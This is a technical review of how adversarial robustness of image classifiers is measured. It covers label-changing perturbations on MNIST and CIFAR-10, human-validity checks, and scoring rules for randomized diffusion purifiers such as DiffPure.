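A model is excessively sensitive if it changes its answer when the true label has not changed, and excessively invariant if it keeps its answer when the true label has changed. Robust accuracy detects only excessive sensitivity because it always compares the model's answer with the original label. The table assumes that the model classified the unaltered image correctly.

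| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| True label unchanged | Right, and earns credit | Wrong, and loses credit |
| True label changed | Wrong, but earns credit | Possibly right, but loses credit |

When a perturbation changes an image's true class, the scoring rewards the model for keeping the old label, which is now wrong. Choosing a smaller perturbation budget doesn't fully solve this, because for some images a small perturbation changes the class while a larger one elsewhere in the picture does not. If the budget is too small to include the class change, the evaluation also misses any failure on the larger, harmless perturbation. A budget big enough to catch that failure also penalises the model for correctly recognising the new class.

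A defence that rounds each pixel to black or white, as Binary ABS does, can be too invariant. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding, so the classifier has to give both the same label.

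### People's labels for altered digits

Jacobsen, Tramèr and their co-authors tested how often small perturbations change the true label of MNIST digits, in 2019 and again in a longer 2020 study. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small shifts, rotations and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to look more like the match. One version tried to change as few pixels as possible, and its successful images had about 26 of their 784 pixels changed on average. Another could change each pixel's value by up to the usual 0.3, or up to 0.4 in the 2020 study. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

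Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Under the stated rule, an alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Maximum norm 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Maximum norm 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Maximum norm 0.4, by program | 37% |
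| Maximum norm 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The distances between digit classes in MNIST rule out a perfect robustness score only at perturbation budgets above about 0.44. But at a budget of 0.3, people already saw a different digit in at least a fifth of the perturbed images.

The success rule seems to have affected these figures too. In the 2019 text, 48 of the few-pixel images and 14 of the maximum-norm images meet the 70% rule, but the table beside it lists 55% and 21%. The table probably includes every image whose most common label was new, since the researchers used that looser rule to choose images for testing models. In the 2020 text, 55 few-pixel images have a new label, 34 have the old one and 18 have no agreed label. These counts add up to 107, although there were only 100 images.

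### How the defended models did

The researchers ran six models on the images whose label had changed. The figures below, from the 2020 study, are the share of those images to which each model gave the same new label as people did. All six models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. An asterisk marks a perturbation outside the limits the defence was designed for.

| Model | Few pixels | Maximum norm 0.3 | Maximum norm 0.4 |
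|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS (without rounding) | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, maximum norm 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean norm 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. But the samples are small. The percentages at 0.3 match fractions of 21 images, so 33% is seven images and 14% is three. The choice of undefended model also makes a large difference. In the 2019 version, the undefended baseline scored 54% on the few-pixel images, lower than two of the five defended models. At 0.3 it scored 0%, as did nearly every other model. The 2019 table alone therefore gives little support to the claim that defences make this problem worse.

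Comparisons within one architecture are better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. The network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on label-changing images at 0.3 and above, even though its ordinary robustness at 0.3 was only 6%. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports that another small network's agreement with people on the hand-altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training.

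The label changes also limit the robust accuracy that a good classifier could reach. A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on every digit that an attacker can turn into another digit within the budget. At 0.3, that is at least 21% of the sample, or 14% under the stricter rule, so its robust accuracy could be at most 79% or 86%. The adversarially trained network in the table has a measured robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3. The ceiling is rough because the sample has only a hundred digits, but a score well above it suggests that the network keeps its original prediction on some images whose true label has changed.

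A certified defence, proved to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, shows the same problem more starkly. On the 100 program-made images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. These agreement rates match the shares of images whose label had not changed (37% and 88% had changed), so the model behaved almost as if nobody had altered the digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and the original answer is often wrong at this budget.

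Binary ABS did well on MNIST at thresholds beyond 0.3, but that result should be re-examined for the same reason. Its robust accuracy at 0.4 is 60%, yet it agreed with people on only 8% of the label-changing images at that threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues use a toy dataset to explain how a model can learn to ignore perturbations that change the true label without losing test accuracy. Each input contains a number that is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second number is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the label in the dataset, but not outside it. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right on the dataset, and no perturbation of 0.99 can flip its answer. But a perturbation just above 0.5 can flip the true label, so an attacker allowed perturbations of up to 0.99 can make the classifier wrong on every input. In MNIST, the number of bright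 pixels may be such a feature, because it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset and survives perturbations of 0.4.

Training on both kinds of altered image reduces the problem but lowers ordinary robust accuracy. Rauter and colleagues got 71.0% agreement on label-changing images and 79.0% ordinary robust accuracy this way, compared with 57.9% and 88.9% from ordinary adversarial training. They needed people to label the training images. When they retrained an undefended network with labels from the generating program, its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, but it fell only to 95.0% with labels from ten people.

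### Label changes at 8/255 on CIFAR-10

MNIST budgets are large. For CIFAR-10, the comparable evidence of label changes available in 2020 came from budgets well above the usual one. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and other work in which 32/255 was enough to blend one class into another.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reports that perturbations at the reference budget of 8/255 can change an image's true label. The team trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which made it fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members classified the attacked version of each of these images and then the clean version, marking their confidence as low or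 high. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, which the researchers call deceptive, most raters gave the same wrong label as the model. The others were ambiguous and showed no clear object. Removing all 727 invalid images leaves 9,273 test images. The model classified 7,371 of these correctly, a robust accuracy of 79.49%.

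Invalid images can also arise in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that the weaker attack used in adversarial training had turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training on that image with the label "horse" teaches the model to ignore a change that people notice, which can make the model excessively invariant.

### How firm the human estimate is

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the attacked test set of 10,000 images. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, and added the number that the average person labelled correctly among the 2,629 it got wrong. The estimate implies that this number was about 1,675, or 64%. The same calculation for GPT-4, which labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 correctly, gives 85.31%.

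Nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. If people mislabelled 1% of them, the estimate would fall to 89.7%, and at 5% it would fall to 86.8%. The attack also targeted the model, not the raters, and one built to confuse people could lower their score further. The researchers say that the figure doesn't describe people under attack. Both points suggest that 90.46% overestimates human robust accuracy.

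The raters were colleagues who knew they were looking at perturbed images, and the web page showed them a running score after each pair of attacked and clean images. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably helped, but labelling thousands of tiny pictures may have made them careless. With only three raters, it is hard to say which effect was larger.

The attack probably did not cause the whole shortfall of about 10% either. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. Depending on whether this means percentage points or a proportion, they still mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the clean versions, or 300 to 400 images. These errors account for three or four of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of a perfect score. The model's clean accuracy implies that it also misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. Some of the 727 invalid images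 may have been poor photographs before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues support their argument with scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs that predict robustness from model size, data and computation. These predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources and perfect synthetic training data. The match with 90.46% is only approximate, because two of their fitted formulas put the remaining loss at 0.48 and 0.52, which their own conversion turns into accuracies of about 90% and 87%. Both lines of evidence put the ceiling below 100%, but they don't fix it to within a percentage point or two.

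### Removing images after the model has failed

The raters looked only at images that the model got wrong, so removing images could raise the model's score but not lower it. AutoAttack also doesn't search for excessive invariance, where a perturbation changes what people see but the model keeps its old answer. Such perturbations may exist within 8/255 of some of the 7,371 images that received full credit.

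The reduced test set would also favour this model over its rivals. Suppose another model has the same 73.71% robust accuracy on the full set but fails on somewhat different images, and withstands the attack on 300 of the 727 that the raters removed. It would score 76.3% on the remaining 9,273 images, while this model would score 79.49%. A fair comparison would need a separate check of the images produced by attacking each model.

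Some correction is still justified, because the standard score penalises a model for agreeing with people about a deceptive image. How large it should be depends on what happens to the 727 images:

| Treatment of the invalid images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as errors | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove all | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Remove ambiguous ones, credit deceptive ones | about 7,655 / 9,557 | 80.1% |
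| Count all as failed attacks | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

All the corrected figures are probably too high. AutoAttack stopped once it had fooled the model and was not required to preserve the image's true label. For some of the 727 images, a smaller or different perturbation might have fooled the model without changing the label. An attack that had to preserve the label would therefore give a score between 73.71% and 80.98%, but finding the exact score would require running that attack.

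The invalid images explain part of the model's shortfall from 100%, but removing them doesn't bring the model any closer to human performance. The estimated human score also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

A validity check can avoid some of this bias if the raters don't know how the tested model did. In *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of models that score the steps of written mathematical solutions, three annotators judged a sample of 500 altered solutions without seeing the type of attack or the tested models' scores. The equivalent for images would be to mix successful and failed attacks and have people label them all before anyone calculates robust accuracy.

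### Current scores and newer tests of validity

The leading CIFAR-10 scores have changed little since 2024. In April 2026 RobustBench still ranked the model from Bartoldson and colleagues first at 8/255, with the uncorrected 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modified version of that model, ranked first in Bunzel's comparison with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack has since lowered its best known figure to 73.10%. The highest published score that no later attack has lowered appears to be 74.97%, from a vision transformer by Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented in 2025. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. Its 1.26-point lead over the 2024 model is much smaller than the 5.78 points that model gained when invalid images were removed, so the lead is weak evidence of which model agrees better with people.

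Newer work requires a successful attack to preserve the true label, which is easy to check when a formula gives that label. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) recomputes the true class after each perturbation in its synthetic task, and counts an attack as successful only if the model's answer changes while the true class stays the same. For its realistic task, it uses the standard definition, which assumes the original label is still correct.

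For photographs, checking whether a perturbation has changed the true label requires asking people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this for attacks without a norm limit, such as recolouring a background. Its definition of an adversarial example requires that people's most common label stays the same, that the model predicts a different one, and that people rate the image as hardly more modified than ordinary images from the same source. The researchers recruited 346 participants online, tested them for colour blindness and comprehension, and found that all six attacks they tried produced noticeable changes. This design is much stronger than having three colleagues label images, but the main result concerns whether people notice the changes, not whether the true label stays the same.

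Norm-limited perturbations can also be visible without changing the true label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people rarely detected small perturbations but detected those at 8/255 much more often, and suggests that 8/255 may be too visible for a truly successful attack. But visibility alone doesn't make an adversarial example invalid, since an image of a horse with visible speckles still shows a horse. Evaluators worried about attacks that people wouldn't notice have reason to choose a smaller budget. If the system runs without human supervision, it may be enough that the true label stays the same.

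Excessive invariance has received less attention in human studies. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) examines large perturbations that leave a model's label unchanged, and notes that researchers have not yet applied the established methods for measuring human perception to this case.

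## Diffusion purification judged on one run, the worst of several or a majority vote

A diffusion purifier's noise differs from run to run, so the same image may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on another. The purifier's score therefore depends on how many runs must go wrong before an attack counts as a success. Published robust accuracy for DiffPure, the best-known purifier, fell from about 71% in 2022 to 17% in 2025 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Stronger attacks account for roughly the first 25 points of that fall, and a change in the success rule accounts for much of the rest.

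### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). The first of its two stages mixes the image with noise:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_a$ is the perturbed image and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each pixel value. The setting $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and $\alpha$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues chose $t^*=0.1$, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.90. The result is 0.95 times the image plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the models' −1 to 1 pixel scale. That is about 41 of the 255 brightness steps, or about five times the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value.

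The second stage removes the noise in about 100 small steps:

$$\hat{x}_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(\hat{x}_t,t)+\sigma_t z_t$$

At each step, a neural network predicts a slightly cleaner image $\mu_\theta$, and the purifier then adds a small amount of new noise $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

Purification is therefore random both in $\epsilon$ and at every denoising step. Two runs on the same image produce slightly different pictures, but the label changes only if the image is close enough to the classifier's decision boundary. Labels change between runs fairly often even without an attacker. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) purified clean CIFAR-10 images ten times each with DiffPure. The classifier was right on 90.98% of runs, but only 76.56% of images were classified correctly in all ten.

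### Four ways to score a random defence

Suppose the defence is run $N$ times on each of $n$ images. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if run $j$ on image $i$ gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a run on image $i$ gives a wrong label.

| Measure | Formula | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Single-run robustness | $1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{i1}$ | $1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ |
| Average robustness | $1-\frac{1}{nN}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}$ | $1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ |
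| Worst-of-N robustness | $1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j A_{ij}$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-p_i)^N$ |
| Majority-vote robustness | share of images whose most common label is correct | for large $N$, at least the share with $p_i<\frac{1}{2}$ |

Single-run robustness is a noisier estimate of the same quantity as average robustness. Worst-of-several and majority-vote robustness can differ greatly from that quantity, depending on how the failures are spread over the images. For example, if 20% of all runs fail, the failures might be spread evenly over the images, or one image in five might fail every time.

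| | Every image fails 20% of runs | One image in five always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average (and expected single-run) | 80% | 80% |
| Worst of 10 | 11% | 80% |
| Majority of 10 | 99% | 80% |

In the first case, an image has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of surviving all ten runs. It loses the majority vote only if at least six of the ten runs go wrong, which has a probability of 0.6%. (If a five–five tie counted against the defence, its majority-vote robustness would be 97%.) The two defences have the same average robustness, but the first scores far below the second on worst-of-10 and well above it on the majority vote.

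A classifier without random components has $p_i$ equal to 0 or 1 for every image, like the defence in the second column, so all four measures give the same score. The choice of rule therefore raises or lowers a purifier's score without affecting an adversarially trained model's, and it can change which of the two scores higher.

Real purifiers lie between the two columns. With perturbations of up to 8/255, Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of images failed on some but not all of their ten DiffPure runs. At 4/255, their strongest attack left 66.62% average robustness but only 35.16% worst-of-10 robustness. The scoring rule also affected how the attacks compared. At the same budget, projected gradient descent left clearly lower average robustness than a cruder attack (69.80% against 76.27%), but almost the same worst-of-10 robustness (41.02% against 40.82%).

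A single run per image is poor evidence about repeated attempts. An image that fails 20% of runs has an 11% chance of surviving ten attempts, but an evaluator who tests it once and assumes the result will always repeat will predict, on average, an 80% chance. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness over $M$ attempts exists only if the evaluator makes at least $M$ runs per image. They report that single runs overestimate DiffPure's robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points, although their text swaps the two underlying figures, 41.7% and 59.6%, so that as written they describe an underestimate.

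### What better gradients changed

A gradient attack on DiffPure must trace each pixel's effect through about 100 denoising steps, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each attack step (expectation over transformation). They reported robust accuracy of 70.64% with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29% with the larger WideResNet-70-16.

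When Lee and Kim used a shortened copy of the process instead, these single-run results fell to 46.84% for the smaller classifier and 51.13% for the larger. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then computed the gradient through the full process by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing everything else as needed. With 200 attack steps and 20 runs averaged at each step, DiffPure scored 45.83%, apparently with the larger classifier, since they compare the figure with 71.29% and 51.13%. Doubling the attack steps gave 46.16% and doubling the runs gave 45.64%, so adding more of either made little difference.

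Single-run figures have barely changed since. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, reported 48.05% for the smaller classifier, using exact gradients but only ten attack steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reported 45.69%. Lee and Kim's approximate gradients had already reached 46.84%, although Kassis and colleagues list that result as 48.28%, which makes their own attack look slightly stronger. The three implementations agree to within about two and a half points, so better gradients would probably not lower DiffPure's single-run score much further.

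Better gradients also changed how much randomness seemed to help. In 2022, Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version that removes the noise without adding any more. The deterministic version scored 39.86% and the random one 70.64%, a difference of 31 points. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with their stronger attack, and the scores were 41.21% for the deterministic version and 45.83% for the random one, a difference of less than 5 points. All of these versions add random noise in the first stage. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the concern that random components can mask the gradients an attack needs, which gives a false sense of robustness. Most of the apparent benefit in 2022 seems to have come from this masking.

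Kassis and colleagues found several faults in the code behind earlier exact-gradient attacks. When code recomputed the intermediate steps, rounding could make the time values slightly different from those in the original run. Over DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the resulting error grew as large as the gradient. Many attacks also averaged the gradient over too few random runs. Earlier work typically used 10 to 20, but the gradient's variance kept falling until about 64. DiffHammer's code produced images using small denoising steps, then calculated gradients at those images for large steps.

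The most serious fault was in attacks on purifiers that use the original input to guide the denoising. The input affects the result through both the noisy image and the guidance, but earlier attacks ignored the guidance. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input *only* as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gets almost no useful gradient. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy with the smaller classifier. After Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient calculation, it scored 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs and 2.73% by the worst of 128. Correcting the gradients accounts for most of the drop, and the choice of rule accounts for the 23 points between the last two figures.

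### What the new success rules changed

The table lists the DiffPure results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Figures in different columns come from different classifiers, so they are not directly comparable. Nie et al., Lee et al. and Li et al. each used 512 test images and Kassis et al. used 256, which adds some noise to any comparison.

| Source | Success rule for the attack | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
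|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Single run fails | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Single run fails | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Single run fails | – | 45.83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any of 10 runs fails, at any attack step | – | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Single run fails | 48.05% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 20 runs fails on the final image | 30.86% | 35.16% |
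| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 10 runs fails, at any attack step | – | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of 10 runs fails, at any attack step | – | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | Single run fails | 45.69% | – |
| Du and colleagues | Average over 50 runs fails | 42.75% | – |

The two results from Kassis and colleagues for the smaller classifier come closest to isolating the effect of the evaluation rule. Robust accuracy was 17 points lower when a failure on any of 20 runs counted than when only one run was judged. The two attacks also differed in length and in the number of runs they averaged, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

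Kassis and colleagues also applied two rules to several attacks on the larger classifier. BPDA, the weakest of these attacks, calculates gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. DiffAttack adds objectives for the intermediate denoising steps. DiffHammer concentrates on the largest group of purification runs that share a weakness, because gradients from the other runs may conflict and cancel out. The full-gradient attack is AutoAttack with the corrected gradients, which the researchers also used in DiffAttack and DiffHammer.

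| Attack on DiffPure | Worst of 10 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| Full gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |

A developer who combined BPDA with a majority vote could report 72.27%, slightly above the 70.72% that Li and colleagues measured for the best adversarially trained model in their comparison, with the same classifier architecture. With the full-gradient attack and the worst-of-10 rule, the score is 17.19% for the same purifier, classifier and budget. The attack and the rule both contribute to the difference. Changing from BPDA to full gradients lowers the score by 33 points under the majority vote and 16 under worst-of-10. Changing from the majority vote to worst-of-10 lowers it by 39 points under BPDA and 22 under full gradients.

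Correcting the gradients made more difference under the worst-of-10 rule than it had for single runs. With the corrections, DiffPure's robustness to DiffHammer fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. GDMP, a purifier that guides the denoising towards the input, showed the same pattern, falling from 27.54% to 7.81%.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selective approach has no advantage over an ordinary full-gradient attack and can even do harm. The majority-vote results appear to support this: the two attacks differ by only three images on DiffPure, and the selective attack is clearly worse on GDMP (25.39% robust accuracy against 16.80%). But under the worst-of-10 rule, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 DiffPure images than the full-gradient attack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. They may be right, but an attack that concentrates on a subset of runs should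 do better when one failed run is enough than when more than half must fail. On GDMP, the two attacks were nearly level under worst-of-10 (7.81% against 7.03%), so the evidence for a real advantage is mixed.

The fall from clean accuracy to worst-of-10 robustness also overstates the damage done by the attack. Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy of 89.06% with one run per image. If clean images had to pass all ten runs, the starting point would be closer to the 76.56% that Wang and colleagues found. Perhaps 12 points of the 72-point fall to 17.19% therefore come from the purifier's unreliability on clean images.

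On ImageNet at 4/255, memory limited Kassis and colleagues to eight runs. With one classifier, DiffPure scored 12.11% by the worst-of-8 rule and 29.69% by majority vote. With another, it scored 21.09% and 32.81%. The gap between the rules is smaller on ImageNet but still large enough to change the rankings in most published comparisons.

### Counting successes while the attack is running

"Worst of 10" understates how many chances the attacker gets in these experiments. Wang, Kassis and their co-authors test ten runs at every attack step and count the attack as successful if any run fails at any step. Kassis and colleagues allow 100 steps, so an image has to survive up to 1,000 runs. If each run had only a 0.3% chance of failing, the image would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs.

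This may explain why DiffPure, with the larger classifier, scored 35.16% when Kassis and colleagues tested 20 runs on the final image, but 17.19% when they tested ten runs at each step. The second test used fewer runs at a time but many more in total. Its attack also had 100 steps instead of 20, so some of the difference probably reflects better perturbations.

The same 35.16% appears in another of their tables as the result for $N=1$, next to 8.59% for GDMP, which also matches GDMP's 20-run result. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the row labelled $N=1$ may contain the 20-run figures. If so, Kassis and colleagues give no single-run result for the larger classifier, and their comparison of one run with ten is unreliable.

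Du and colleagues object to counting the first failure during an attack, because the defence may handle an image correctly nearly every time after failing on it once by chance. They save the perturbed images and test them again with fresh randomness. Their rule averages the classifier's scores for each class over many runs and picks the class with the highest average, which works much like a majority vote. They applied this rule to their own attack and to DiffAttack, with DiffPure and the smaller classifier.

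| | Robust accuracy, 1 fresh run | Robust accuracy, 50 fresh runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' attack | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |

The original report on DiffAttack gave DiffPure a robust accuracy of 46.88%, almost 15 points lower than in the 50-run test. A single fresh run accounts for more than half of that gap.

Averaging more runs makes each image more likely to get the result, right or wrong, that most of its individual runs give. This raised the score under DiffAttack, where many images had failed on only a minority of runs, and lowered it under the stronger attack, which had made more images fail on most runs. Lee and Kim found that combining up to 40 runs raised clean accuracy by as much as 8.17 points but barely changed robust accuracy, which suggests that gains and losses roughly cancelled out under their attack. Too few validation runs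 can therefore make a defence look either stronger or weaker than it would with many.

Whether an attack should count as successful at the first misclassification depends on where the attacker tests images. If the attacker sends each intermediate image to the live service, only one has to get through, so counting the first misclassification is correct. If the attacker prepares the image on a private copy of the system, the live service will draw new noise when it processes that image, so the evaluation should measure how often the finished image is misclassified on fresh runs.

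### Which rule fits a deployed system

Worst-of-N robustness describes a service that purifies each submission once and an attacker who may submit the image N times, while majority-vote robustness describes a service that purifies each submission N times and takes a vote. A developer who deploys single-run purification can't properly advertise a majority-vote score, since that score measures a different defence.

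Wang and colleagues justify the worst-of-N rule with the example of logging in, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a perturbed image has a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt, the attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts, 40% within ten and more than 99% within a hundred. A limit of ten attempts assumes that the service blocks the account after repeated failures. Kassis and colleagues reply that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier submissions, so an attacker can retry without limit. On that view, single-run purification is adequate only if the chance of failure is negligible for nearly every image.

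The number of attempts should therefore come from the service's own limits, as ten is arbitrary. Some uses need no worst-case rule. When a classifier sorts a photo collection and each mistake does about the same harm, the average failure rate is the right measure. Each of the $n$ images contributes at most $1/n$ to average robustness, so a few fragile images can't dominate it, contrary to one of Kassis and colleagues' reasons for rejecting it. Their other objection, that it mixes up failed runs with vulnerable images, is sound, as the 80% in both columns of the example shows.

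Voting doesn't remove the problem of repeated attempts either. An attacker can resubmit an image to a voting service, which will draw ten new runs and vote again. An image that fails 20% of runs has only a 6% chance of losing at least one of ten such votes. But an image that fails 45% of runs has a 26% chance of losing a single vote and a 95% chance of losing at least one of ten. Using more runs per vote helps such images, and DiffPure's majority-vote robustness rose from 39.45% with ten runs to 47.72% with 128, even though the second test's attack used more accurate gradients. Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack limited by perceptual distance instead of a pixel norm, and it defeated the vote almost completely.

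Those extra runs take computing time. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues found that purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.29 seconds for one run, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128. They recommend ten runs as a practical default and 64 to 128 where security matters more than speed. Ten runs add little time in this test because one run on a single image leaves most of the processor idle. A busy service could fill the processor with 128 different images and purify each once in about 0.2 seconds per image, whereas ten runs each would take about 2 seconds per image. At ImageNet's resolution, one run takes about 7 seconds and eight take about 25, so there is less idle capacity to use.

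All of these attacks also require access to the purifier, the classifier and their parameters. Many people who could resubmit an image to a website have none of these. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on a dataset of street-number photographs at 8/255, using three attacks that only query the system and one that prepares its images on an undefended model. DiffPure kept between 91% and 93% accuracy, while the best adversarially trained model kept between 67% and 89%. Under the white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model did better than DiffPure. A worst-of-N figure from a white-box attack measures robustness to a very well-informed attacker who can try many times. This suits a security-critical system whose model may leak, but is pessimistic for an ordinary web service.

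### What purification papers report

Most papers that propose a purifier still use something close to the single-run rule. Li and colleagues repeated the attack three times on 512 images. Their purifier ADBM, which they train to remove adversarial perturbations, scored 47.7% at 8/255, against 42.2% for a faster version of DiffPure. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) gives means and standard deviations over five runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim also averaged five runs, on 512 images. Their purifier combines ten purification runs for each prediction, while the basic DiffPure procedure uses one, and it scored 55.82% against DiffPure's 46.84%. The ten runs probably explain little of that lead, because combining runs hardly changed robust accuracy in their other tests.

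ADBM's lead of 5.5 points is much smaller than the 17 points that DiffPure lost when Kassis and colleagues counted an image as a failure if any of 20 runs failed. The lead could disappear or reverse under another rule if ADBM's failures are spread over more images than DiffPure's. The same uncertainty applies to newer purifiers such as *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise.

The standard deviation across repeated evaluations does not show whether the same images fail every time or different images fail in different runs. With 512 images, the standard deviation of accuracy would be about 1.8 points if every image failed in 20% of runs, and zero if one image in five always failed and the rest never did. Repeated attacks also add variation, so the deviations of 1 to 2 points in these papers are compatible with many patterns of failure.

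These results lack the number of failed runs for each image. If an evaluator makes 50 runs per image and publishes those counts, readers can estimate average robustness, majority-vote robustness and worst-case robustness over any number of runs up to 50. Saving the perturbed images, as Du and colleagues do, also lets other researchers add runs without repeating the computationally intensive attack, although a new success rule may still require a new attack. Most of the results also cover only a single reference budget, apart from Wang and colleagues' additional test at 4/255.

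## Diffusion purification under pixel limits and perceptual limits

DiffPure reaches 47.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote over 128 purification runs when attackers may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. When Kassis and colleagues tested the same vote against an attacker limited by perceptual distance, a learned measure of how different two images look, robust accuracy fell to 3.13%. How strongly this drop counts against DiffPure depends on what the perceptual limit allows and how its value was set.

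### How LPIPS compares images

The measure they used is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It passes both images through an image-recognition network, whose early layers respond to edges and small patterns and whose later layers respond to larger shapes. It then compares the responses at every position in several layers:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot\big(y^{l}_{hw}-y'^{\,l}_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

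Here $y^{l}_{hw}$ is the vector of responses to image $x$ at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, scaled to length one, and $y'^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the same for $x'$. Layer $l$ has $H_l\times W_l$ positions. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to people's judgements of which distorted image looks closer to an original. Identical images have a distance of zero. Like much work on image reconstruction, *A generative approach for lensless imaging in low-light conditions* (2025) uses LPIPS because it follows human vision more closely than pixel-by-pixel measures do.

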